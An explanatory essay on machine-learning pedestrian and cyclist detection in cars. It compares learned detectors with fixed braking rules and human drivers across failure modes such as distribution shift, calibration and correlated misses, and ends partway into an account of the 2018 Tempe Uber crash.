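# Machine-Learning Detection and Human Judgement in Safety-Critical Monitoring: The Case of Pedestrians and Cyclists

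## Fixed rules, learned detectors and human watchkeepers

Safety-critical monitoring means watching an activity continuously for hazards that will injure or kill people unless something responds in time. Lifeguards and smoke alarms both do this. For most of the twentieth century, monitoring relied on either people or fixed rules. A fixed rule is a condition and a response that an engineer wrote in advance, such as "if the smoke passes this density, sound the horn". More recently, operators have begun to use learned detectors for part of the work. A learned detector is software that finds and labels objects using parameters fitted to example data, rather than conditions that someone wrote down. The data is typically a large collection of images in which people have drawn a box round every pedestrian.

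Road vehicles are the best documented case of learned detection in safety-critical monitoring. Anyone approving such a detector needs to know what it takes over from rules and people, and what kind of organisation it must operate within. Sociologists were debating the organisational question long before cars had learned detectors.

### High-reliability operation and Perrow's objection

A high-reliability operation is an organisation that runs a hazardous activity with very few accidents by looking for early signs of failure. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, traces the research to the mid-1980s, when she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin took it up at the University of California, Berkeley. Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied why so little went wrong in operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

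In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) describe five habits of organisations that handle surprises well. These organisations track small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, practise recovering from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions. The book's main example is an organisation that did none of this well enough. In May 2000, fire crews in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres of hazardous undergrowth. The man in charge had rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that he found on the internet. The correct scale was 1, 3 and 5, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed that the online version was wrong. The burn was therefore rated low to moderate in difficulty instead of moderate to high, and he asked for too few people. On the first night the crew could not put out one edge of the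 fire, a small sign that the plan was wrong. The fire went on to destroy 235 homes.

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, had come to a much gloomier view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties together make some accidents inevitable, or "normal". One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. The other is tight coupling, in which trouble spreads faster than anyone can step in. Extra safety devices do not make such a system safe, because each one adds more interactions. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) accepted that regulation, training and mindfulness always help somewhat, but still concluded that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

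Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think that both Perrow and the Berkeley high reliability researchers defined their terms too loosely. Perrow's chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners have a low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He places manufacturing in a supposedly safer category, although oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. The Berkeley researchers treated air traffic control as tightly coupled, but it is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake.

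Perrow's forecast for whole industries looks wrong, but the mechanism he described still holds, and designers can choose how tightly coupled a system is. A car that approaches a crossing at 30 km/h instead of 50 has more time to recover from an error, whatever detector it carries. Leveson and colleagues also insist that reliability and safety are different, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to machine learning. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. A good benchmark score is necessary for safety but cannot establish it, because it measures only one component.

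### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Take a man standing at the kerb thirty metres ahead of a car, about to cross. Between him and the brakes lie six steps.

The first step is sensing, which is mostly physics and hand-written signal processing. A camera records the person's colour and outline, radar measures distance and speed from an echo, and lidar times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the weaknesses of each sensor. Fog, rain and snow blur the camera image, and snowflakes add false points to the lidar cloud. Radar works in all of these conditions but resolves little detail at long range.

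Detection then picks out the part of the data that contains something. On camera images, this step is nearly always learned. Some networks propose likely regions and examine each one, while others go from pixels to boxes in a single pass, which is generally quicker. Traditional radar detection uses a formula that compares the strength of an echo with a threshold. Classification attaches labels and scores, such as 0.80 for "pedestrian" and 0.15 for "post", and is usually done by the same network that produces the box.

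Tracking links separate detections of one object over time into a track, which gives the object's speed and direction. If the man's box moves 14 centimetres between two measurements a tenth of a second apart, the track gives his speed as 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace. Engineers used to do this with estimation filters, which are written equations of motion. Pandharipande and colleagues report that learned methods have mostly replaced these filters for lidar. Path prediction extends the track into the future, by several seconds according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Developers now commonly train this step too, using recordings of how people and vehicles moved.

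In the last step, the response, the system chooses a manoeuvre and turns it into brake pressure and steering angle. Developers have traditionally written the rules for this step by hand, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still describes path planning as mostly rule-based in systems that keep the steps separate. It adds that such rules often adapt poorly to varied real roads. The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which developers train all the steps together based on the final driving behaviour.

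Commercial systems are hard to classify as either rule-based or learned. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes a learned model that generates the trajectory and a separate layer that verifies it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, yet the company calls it "AI-based". A buyer who is told that a system has a hard backstop should ask which parts of it are hand-written rules.

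*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests in simulation whether it matters if a driving system's last step, planning, is learned or written by people. Look froze the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end research model, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners that used the same detections and forecasts. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the detector did not cause at least those collisions. The simulator inserted only cars, so the figures do not carry over to pedestrians, but they show that a collision alone is not enough to identify which step failed.

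### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a hazard that is present but that the detector does not report (a false negative). A false alarm is a report of a hazard where none exists (a false positive). The two pull against each other because of how a detector turns a score into a report. Suppose it gives each part of the scene a score s and reports a pedestrian whenever s reaches a threshold t. Then

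miss rate = P(s < t, given a pedestrian)

false-alarm rate = P(s ≥ t, given no pedestrian)

Raising the detection threshold t can only increase the number of missed pedestrians and reduce the number of false alarms, or leave them unchanged. Lowering t does the reverse. There would be no trade-off if pedestrians always scored higher than everything else. Better sensors and better training reduce the overlap in scores, but some remains, for example when a pedestrian in a dark coat is in front of a dark hedge eighty metres away at night.

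Radar engineers explicitly trade off false alarms against missed detections. In constant false alarm rate detection, as Pandharipande and colleagues describe it, the engineer first fixes the probability of a false alarm. The software then sets its threshold from the average echo strength nearby and detects as much as it can within that limit, missing the rest.

A vehicle can tolerate very few false alarms. A detector that examines the scene ten times a second does so 36,000 times an hour. If one examination in ten thousand produces a phantom pedestrian, that makes three or four an hour, and a car that brakes hard for each of them will eventually be hit from behind. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several detections in a row before the system trusts a track, but this delays the response. Waiting for three detections takes at least two tenths of a second after the first, and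 at 50 km/h the car covers nearly three metres in that time. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the delay may be as harmful as a missed detection.

False alarms are a bigger problem when targets are rare. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites fifteen deployments of face recognition by the South Wales police, who caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but received 2,451 false alarms. The paper gives a false alarm rate of 91.3%, which is the share of alarms that were wrong. The share of innocent passers-by who set off an alarm could still be tiny if the crowds were large. Anyone comparing two detectors needs to check which of these rates a supplier is quoting.

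Dietterich considers whether someone can check an alarm before acting on it. A police team at a public event can have a person check every match. An officer with a body camera has no such opportunity when facing someone who may be armed, and Dietterich would not deploy the technology there at all. A braking system is much more like the officer's case, because any check has to finish within a fraction of a second.

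### The same kerb under a rule, a detector and a person

The simplest fixed rule for the man at the kerb brakes whenever distance divided by closing speed falls below a set time. Its great merit is that an engineer can work out on paper where it succeeds. Let the set time be τ, the delay before the brakes bite δ, and the deceleration a. A car at speed v stops short of a person standing in its path if

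vτ ≥ vδ + v²/2a, that is, if v ≤ 2a(τ − δ)

With τ = 1.5 seconds, δ = 0.3 seconds and a = 7 metres per second squared, the limit is 16.8 metres per second, or about 60 km/h. Above that speed the rule fires too late, and anyone can calculate this before the car is built. The rule also does not depend on recognising pedestrians. It works for any solid object, provided the sensor measures its distance correctly.

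Fixed rules have trouble when the man moves. Suppose he is two metres to the side of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, while the car is thirty metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. A rule that considers only the lane ahead will not react to him for 1.4 seconds. By then the car is ten metres away and needs eighteen to stop. If the rule also covers the pavement, the car will brake for lamp posts and bus queues. Radar has a similar problem, because the software has to tell an overhead sign from something lying in the road.

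There is little direct evidence on how such a trigger compares with a learned system in traffic. The closest is a simulation test that Look cites, in which a simple braking rule scored higher than UniAD's learned planner. But the rule relied on UniAD's learned obstacle detections, so it replaced only the planner.

Unlike the trigger, a learned detector can distinguish a pedestrian from a nearby lamp post, which lets later steps forecast where the pedestrian is going. It also covers every direction the cameras cover for as long as the power is on. However, nobody can derive its limits on paper, as they can for the braking rule. Engineers have to run it on labelled examples and count how often it is right. How well those results predict its performance on the street depends on how closely the examples resemble the street, and a detector may fail on a person unlike any it was trained on.

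Detection scores can also mislead. A standard measure of a detector's box is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box that leaves out a tenth of a pedestrian and includes nothing else scores 0.90, while one that covers the whole pedestrian with a generous margin might score 0.67. If the planner treats everything outside the box as empty road, the second box is safer. Pandharipande and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that a better score need not mean a safer prediction. They also point out that a distant pedestrian should count for less than one close by. Standards bodies recognise part of this gap between scores and safety. ISO 26262 deals with hardware faults and ordinary software faults, while ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough.

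An attentive driver slows down when she notices that a man at the kerb is looking at his phone, or when a ball rolls out between two parked cars and there is not yet anyone to detect. She can also make sense of a scene she has never met before. The advance evidence about her consists of an eyesight test, a driving test taken perhaps decades ago, and her record since, which is less than people tend to assume. Drivers' attention lapses, and statistics on millions of them, though informative about drivers in general, cannot show whether this one will be looking at the road when it matters.

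### Driver assistance and automated driving

Whether that driver is there depends on the kind of system. A driver assistance system steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. One example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes on its own when it judges a collision imminent. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within stated limits, such as certain streets in certain weather, and nobody in the vehicle has to watch. Industry documents often write "Level 2" for assistance that steers and controls speed together under a driver's supervision, and "Level 4" for automated driving that needs no human to take over within its limits. The same learned detector could serve in either, but the consequences of a miss differ. With assistance, an attentive driver may still brake, so a designer can set the threshold high to avoid phantom braking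 and accept more misses. An automated vehicle has no driver to catch a miss, so the designer has to provide another safeguard. A good record under supervision is therefore weak evidence for driving without it, because the driver is responsible for part of that record. Waymo has a commercial interest in the alternative, but this reasoning supports its description of the plan to improve a driver assistance system until it can drive alone as "a false summit".

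## Listing the failures that learned detection adds

Designing a safeguard against misses requires knowing what causes them. Research on learned detection describes eight kinds of failure that an assessor can start from. Some of them also affect fixed rules.

Most of a detector's errors are harmless, because most objects are far from the car's path. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored errors on two public driving datasets by their consequences. For a missed object, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake or swerve, and for a phantom object, how much speed it would lose. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose. Other thresholds would give other percentages, but a raw count of errors is a poor measure of danger.

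### No written definition of a pedestrian

A colleague can read an engineer's braking rule and look for what it leaves out, but nobody can check a learned detector this way, because no document states what counts as a pedestrian. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* why this matters for certification. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hardware and software faults, assumes that engineers specify a component completely and then verify each stage of the design against that specification, whereas a learned detector has a training set instead of a specification.

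*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a training set is a finite list of examples and a specification also covers cases that nobody has listed. For example, the rule "brake for anything solid within twenty metres" applies to objects that its author never imagined. But ten million labelled pictures of people walking do not settle whether a man lying in the road under a blanket is a pedestrian.

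*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an "implicit specification", so an assessor can at least examine the data. If the labellers drew no boxes around people sitting on the ground, the data define those people as background. The instructions given to the labellers are therefore worth reading.

This gap appears during assessment, when the supplier cannot say which kinds of pedestrian the detector covers. It has no distinct symptom on the road. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that engineers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify, so testing remains incomplete no matter how much they do.

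Partial rules can help a little. Salay and colleagues suggest that, since no pedestrian is nine feet tall, software could reject any "pedestrian" above that height. Such a rule removes false alarms but cannot find people the detector has missed. Salay and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a full definition of a pedestrian, because people seem to learn such categories partly from examples.

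### Unfamiliar conditions and rare appearances

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a detector's training data and the conditions in which it is used. A cyclist in the rain at dusk, with headlights behind her, may look very little like the cyclists in training images taken on sunny afternoons. The detector's parameters stay the same, but the score it gives her falls below a threshold that its designers chose for better weather.

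In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of a widely used camera detector so that it missed no more than 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per night image, too many for any braking system to be usable. The detector had learned from everyday photographs, not driving scenes, and the figures cover all kinds of object, so they should not be read as miss rates for pedestrians in a production car. Even so, a threshold's miss rate is known only for the conditions in which someone has measured it.

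Pooling the weather conditions does not solve the problem. On a separate collection of bad-weather photographs, Taylor and colleagues set a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand together, again aiming for a 20% miss rate. With that threshold, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog.

Detectors can also fail in perfect weather when a person looks unusual. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a training set with nobody in a certain type of clothing. A removal man whose head and chest are hidden behind a large cardboard box is another plausible case.

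This failure is very hard to notice in service. As Taylor and colleagues put it, "a miss leaves no trace at run time". The car drives on as though the road were empty, and its log shows nothing unusual. People find out only if another sensor detects the person, someone later watches the video, or there is a collision.

Suppliers may offer a monitor that raises an alarm when the input looks unfamiliar, but this differs from an alarm for missed people. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) counts an image as unsafe if the detector fails to match even one person in it with a sufficiently overlapping box. By that definition, a monitor for unfamiliar input would raise a false alarm on a strange snowy scene where the detector finds everyone, and would raise no alarm on an ordinary street where the detector overlooks one man by a hedge.

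The distance trigger from the kerb example works for any solid object, so it would have braked for the man behind the box if he was in the lane. It would also work in the dark if it used radar or lidar, which send out their own signal, although thick fog could still make lidar fail.

### Confident errors and calibration

A detector attaches a confidence to each report. Si, Krini and colleagues warn in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* that this number expresses how well the input fits the function the network has learned, which need not match the real probability that the report is right. Reports with a confidence of 0.9 may therefore be right more or less than 90% of the time.

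Calibration is the agreement between the two. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the condition for perfect calibration, which amounts to

P(correct, given confidence p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians with confidence 0.9 and another 100 with confidence 0.6. If it is perfectly calibrated, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are pedestrians. Suppose a check finds only 70 and 55. The gaps are then 0.20 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by the number of reports in each group, gives a calibration error of 0.125, or 12.5%. The detector is overconfident in both groups, and more so in the one with higher confidence.

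This matters because designers use confidence to decide what to ignore. Say they are willing to accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and a box has probability p of being a real person. Ignoring it costs λp on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p. They should keep it when λp ≥ 1 − p, that is, when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

Taylor and colleagues build their method on this rule. With λ = 9, the cut-off is 0.1. If 20% of the boxes that the detector scores at 0.05 contain real people, the software discards pedestrians whom its designers had decided to keep.

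*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks were becoming less well calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors. It also reported a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. The remedy does less for object detectors. When Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues tried it on a camera detector in *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), the calibration error fell only from 8.6% to 7.9%. A more flexible correction, fitted separately to each class of object, did much better on familiar data. They then tested that correction on artificially corrupted data without refitting it.

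| Detector | Calibration error, familiar data | Calibration error, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, uncorrected | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, corrected by class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar, uncorrected | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, corrected by class | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The correction still helps on corrupted data, but much of the error returns. Beemelmanns and colleagues also designed a version that accounts for how unfamiliar each detected object is. It reduced the errors on corrupted data only slightly further, to 7.2% for the camera and 6.9% for the lidar. All these figures are averages over ten object classes, one of which is pedestrians.

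A supplier can quote a low calibration error for a detector that is badly calibrated in some conditions, because the figure is an average over all detections. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections with confidence 0.9, 900 by day and 100 at night. If 855 of the daytime detections and 45 of the night detections are right, then 900 of the 1,000 are right and the calibration looks perfect, even though more than half of the night detections are wrong.

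The usual measure of calibration error also leaves out misses, because a pedestrian the detector didn't box has no confidence score to check. A detector that reported only the ten easiest people in a crowd of a hundred, each with confidence 1.0, would have a calibration error of zero.

Recalibration does not correct wrong answers either. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* recalibrated all its image classifiers before searching for confident errors, so poor calibration could not explain the errors it found. On the road, a detector might label a cyclist waiting beside a signpost as "post" with confidence 0.95. That output would give the planner no indication that the label might be wrong. A distance trigger produces no confidence score, so it avoids this failure, but it also cannot flag a doubtful reading.

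### Labels that change from frame to frame

A detector usually processes each camera frame more or less independently, and its results can differ from one frame to the next. Madala and Do describe software that identifies a pedestrian in one frame but not in the next, although it can clearly identify her. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) gives a working definition of a miss that lasts a single frame. The object scores at least 0.5 in the frames immediately before and after the miss, but in the missed frame it scores below 0.6 and at most 90% of its score in the previous frame.

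Missing an object in one frame seldom matters, since the tracker can estimate its position until the next detection. A changed label can cause more trouble, because software often forecasts movement according to the type of object. If a crossing cyclist is moving at 5 metres per second, the software forecasts that she will travel 10 metres in two seconds. If the label switches to "pedestrian" and the software assumes a walking pace, the forecast drops to under 3 metres. The car's path may then appear blocked in one frame and clear in the next. The problem is worse if the software discards the object's history whenever the label changes, as happened before the fatal Tempe crash of 2018.

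An assessor can find this failure by replaying recordings frame by frame. An average score does not reveal it, because a detector that loses one frame in ten still scores 90%. A distance trigger has no labels to change, though its range readings can drop out briefly, a problem engineers have dealt with for as long as they have used radar.

### Misses that persist across frames

The reassuring argument about misses goes as follows. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in any one frame, and it examines ten frames a second. For the system to overlook her for a whole second, it must miss her ten times in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is

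0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or 1 in 10 billion. The trouble is the word "independent". If the detector missed her because her dark coat blends into a dark hedge, then a tenth of a second later the coat and the hedge are still there. The next frame is almost the same picture, and the detector will most likely give the same answer. If the cause lasts for the whole second, the chance of missing her in all ten frames is close to the chance of missing her in one, which is 1 in 10.

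Reality lies somewhere between, but not comfortably in the middle. Let q be the share of encounters in which something hides the pedestrian from the detector in every frame, and let m be the chance of an independent miss per frame in all the others. Then

P(missed in all n frames) = q + (1 − q)mⁿ

Suppose q is only 1% and m is 9.1%, so that the average miss rate per frame is still 10%. Over ten frames the second term is close to zero, and the chance of a miss in all ten frames is about 1 in 100. That is a hundred million times the figure for independent misses, although only a tenth of the misses have a lasting cause. More frames will not help, because they reduce only the second term.

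The result is similar when the cause of a miss fades over time. If the chance of a miss is 10% in the first frame and 90% in each frame that follows a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 26.

Published work makes the independence assumption. Si and colleagues start with a detector that scores 90.2% and count a pedestrian as present if at least two of three frames contain a detection, which raises their score to 97.3%. The arithmetic is correct for three independent frames, but consecutive video frames are not independent. The 90.2% is also an average precision, a benchmark score that combines misses with false alarms, so it is not the probability of detecting a pedestrian.

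Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". They show that the independence assumption, which makes a test report too optimistic, can also make a tracker drop a real object too soon. In a recorded drive, a lidar detector missed a distant car for three frames in a row, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb lidar pulses. Before the misses, the tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car being there. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, three in a row count as strong evidence that the car has gone, and the probability falls to 11%. If the tracker allows for misses that last, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

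How much this matters in practice depends on the detector. When Motro and Ghosh made their tracker account for the tendency of misses to persist, a standard tracking score rose from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak detector but only from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. They tested the tracker on vehicles, which are larger and easier to detect than people.

The length of the gaps in detection therefore matters. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that the worst error, such as losing an object for a long interval, may matter more than the average error over the same time. Their simulation therefore sets the average detection rate and the typical length of a gap separately. A detector that finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames could have gaps of a tenth of a second or of a full second. A car at 50 km/h travels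 1.4 metres during the shorter gap and 14 metres during the longer one.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts how many consecutive missed detections lead to a crash when a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the miss rate is 10% and misses are independent, the probability of fourteen in a row is 1 in 100 trillion. Using this figure in a safety case would mean assuming that nothing ever stays hidden for fourteen frames.

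Some persistent misses end early enough for the car to stop. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) follows one real pedestrian whom the detector did not find until the car was 2.5 seconds away, and describes this as typical of longer tracks. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, and it needs 18 metres to stop if it brakes promptly on a dry road. Distance stops causing misses as the car approaches, but a dark coat in front of a dark hedge may continue to cause them.

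### Small changes in the picture, large changes in the output

A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and a network combines them in ways that nobody has mapped. For some images, a small change is enough to switch the output from "cyclist" to no detection. If an ordinary street scene is one of these images, a shadow across a bicycle frame may cause the network to miss the cyclist, even though a human observer would hardly notice the difference.

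*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a road test in which a car approached a stop sign at 10 miles per hour while a person partly hid the sign. The detector's confidence in the sign began high and then reversed, an error that most endangers the person standing in front of the sign. Covering part of a sign is a larger change than a shadow, but most drivers would still have treated it as a stop sign.

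This kind of instability is one cause of the flickering labels, so an assessor may first notice it as flicker. Altering an image slightly and running the detector again also tests for it directly. Engineers can state the requirement exactly: the output for image x must stay the same for every image that differs from x by no more than a stated amount. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* contrasts this with the requirement that matters most, to find everything relevant to control, which nobody knows how to state so precisely. Stability alone does not make a detector useful, since one that never reports anybody is perfectly stable.

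Fixed rules can also change their output abruptly. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds brakes at 1.49 and does nothing at 1.51. But the rule's author chose that threshold, in a physically meaningful quantity, and a tester knows to try values on either side of it.

### Some people are harder to detect than others

A detector can have an excellent average and still miss many people in a particular group. Suppose that 95% of the pedestrians in a test are adults and 5% are children, and that the detector finds 96% of the adults and 76% of the children. Its overall score is 95%, which doesn't show that it misses children at six times the rate of adults.

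The obvious mechanism is that the training data contain too few examples of some people. Madala and Do mention race, gender and clothing as attributes that a dataset may not cover. Children are also shorter, so they cover fewer pixels at a given distance and are more easily hidden by a parked car. Researchers have measured gaps between groups, though not all in the same direction.

Detectors also miss people in some poses more often than in others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found that they more often missed people whose legs were together, as when someone waits at a crossing. They also missed people seen from the side more often than those facing towards or away from the car. People crossing in front of a car are seen from the side, and these are the people it most needs to detect. People with straight arms had higher miss rates than those with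 bent arms, even though they were three times as common in the data. This result shows that collecting more examples of a neglected group, though sensible, may not close the gap.

Unequal performance can be seen only when someone labels the group or pose in the test data and scores each one separately. Until then, the only evidence may be separate incidents that nobody has connected. A fixed rule can be just as unfair, but a reviewer could read it and object. For example, software told to ignore anything under 1.2 metres tall, to avoid braking for litter bins, would also ignore most small children.

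### A retrained version that loses an old ability

Developers retrain detectors to fix the problems they find, but a new version may fail to detect people whom the old one detected. Salay and colleagues explain that training adjusts the parameters step by step until the error stops falling, which can happen at many different parameter values. Even with the same data, a second run may end at different values. Changing the data may change the result again, including for cases unrelated to the reason for retraining.

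A new version of a detector can miss people whom the old version found, even if it misses fewer people overall. For example, the old version might miss 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians and cyclists in a test. Developers then add training pictures of people in the rain, and the new version misses only 80. Those 80 may include 30 people whom the old version found, perhaps cyclists with panniers, in which case the new version has gained 50 people and lost 30. The totals show only the net gain of 20, and the losses appear only in a person-by-person comparison of the two versions.

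Salay and colleagues infer this hazard from how training works and do not report a measured case, so they leave open how often it happens or how large the losses are. They are still right that parts of an earlier safety assessment are difficult to reuse for a retrained network, so an approval should name the version it covers.

Programmers also break old functions when they repair new ones, but with a fixed rule they can compare the old and new versions line by line. If they change the braking time from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds, every other condition stays the same, and they can calculate the effect of the change.

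### How much of this is new

Detection systems with fixed rules have missed objects for decades, and radar braking is the best-known case. A car moving at 14 metres per second receives echoes from signs, bridges, drain covers and parked cars, and it closes on those straight ahead at 14 metres per second. Braking for each of them would make the car undrivable. Engineers therefore wrote filters that discard echoes from stationary objects, identified by a closing speed that matches the car's own. Owner's manuals have long warned that radar-based systems may not react to a stopped vehicle.

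Such a filter can also discard moving people, because this type of radar measures speed only along the line from the sensor to the object. If a cyclist crosses the road at 5 metres per second, thirty metres ahead of the car and three metres to one side, her speed along that line is only about 5 × 3/30, or 0.5 metres per second. A filter that treats anything within 1 metre per second of stationary as part of the road would remove her in frame after frame, even though no component was at fault.

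A rule can also be badly wrong when conditions change, much as a detector trained on clear days is at night. The braking rule for the man at the kerb worked up to about 60 km/h, assuming a dry road on which the car can slow by 7 metres per second squared. On packed snow the car might manage only 2, and the same formula then gives a limit of 17 km/h.

Safety engineers disagree about how much machine learning changes their work. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, say it is widely accepted that machine learning is "disruptive for safety engineering methods". Salay and colleagues grant that a bad training set or a badly chosen network is a new type of fault, but such a fault can only produce a wrong output for some input, as faults in ordinary software also do. Existing methods for analysing the consequences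 of a wrong output should therefore still apply, and Molloy (2022) adapts one of them to the perception system of a road vehicle. The two positions are compatible because machine learning changes how engineers find the cause of a missed pedestrian beforehand, but not how dangerous the miss is.

By that test, the missing definition is a new kind of failure. Anyone who read the radar filter could work out that it would discard a crossing cyclist, and anyone with the braking formula can work out the limit on snow, but reading a network won't reveal which cyclists it discards. Nor will it reveal where a small change makes the output jump, since nobody chose those points, or which abilities disappeared in retraining, since no line of code shows the loss. Jumps in output and lost abilities are old problems, but reviewers used to be able to find them on paper.

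Fixed-rule systems also suffer from distribution shift, persistent misses and unequal performance. Whether these failures are more or less frequent with learned detection is unclear, because hardly anyone has tested both approaches on the same pedestrians, but they are harder to foresee. Changing labels are more common with learned detection because a distance trigger has no labels. Confident error is only partly new. Instruments have always given wrong readings, but Si and colleagues point out that a traditional sensor comes with a stated measurement uncertainty. A network's confidence score looks similar but has no such basis.

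Systems without learned components can also create hazards when nothing has failed, but learning makes these hazards easier to overlook in a written safety analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, unintended activation of this feature received the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. Yet a learned component that wrongly classifies a road as suitable could prompt the driver to let go where she needs to steer. An assessor should not accept "not safety-relevant" as a reason for leaving a learned component out of the analysis.

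Despite these failures, learned detectors can recognise a person by appearance in a cluttered street, which fixed rules have never managed. When they succeed, the car can slow down before someone at the kerb steps into the road. Salay and colleagues think that learning may be required for this task because the category is hard to define. Motro and Ghosh report that simple handmade rules are difficult to apply to most camera tasks, and that engineers have used learned methods on images for decades. With laser scanners, handmade models could identify nearby vehicles or pedestrians, but developers turned to learned detectors once they wanted cars to handle many kinds of object over a wider area. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) illustrates the difficulty of the task. It sorted a learned detector's false alarms and found that the most common were background objects,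 mainly upright ones.

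## Tracing one missed pedestrian: the Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The crash is believed to be the first fatal pedestrian accident involving a self-driving vehicle (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03). Its investigators obtained the software's log of the objects it detected, how it labelled them and where it expected them to go. With that log, an assessor can ask at each step whether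 the fault lay in something the software had learned, something an engineer wrote, the operator or the company.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber had mapped and its fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The system was meant to do all the driving on this route, but it was still in development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

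Herzberg was crossing at night, on a dry road with street lighting, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there, although a brick pattern beside them looked like a path. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and investigators concluded that her crossing was unsafe, unlawful and possibly a result of drug use. A pedestrian crossing away from an intersection in the dark is also an ordinary hazard for a driving system. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, noted in a concurring statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark.

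### What the software recorded

The car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) and had begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
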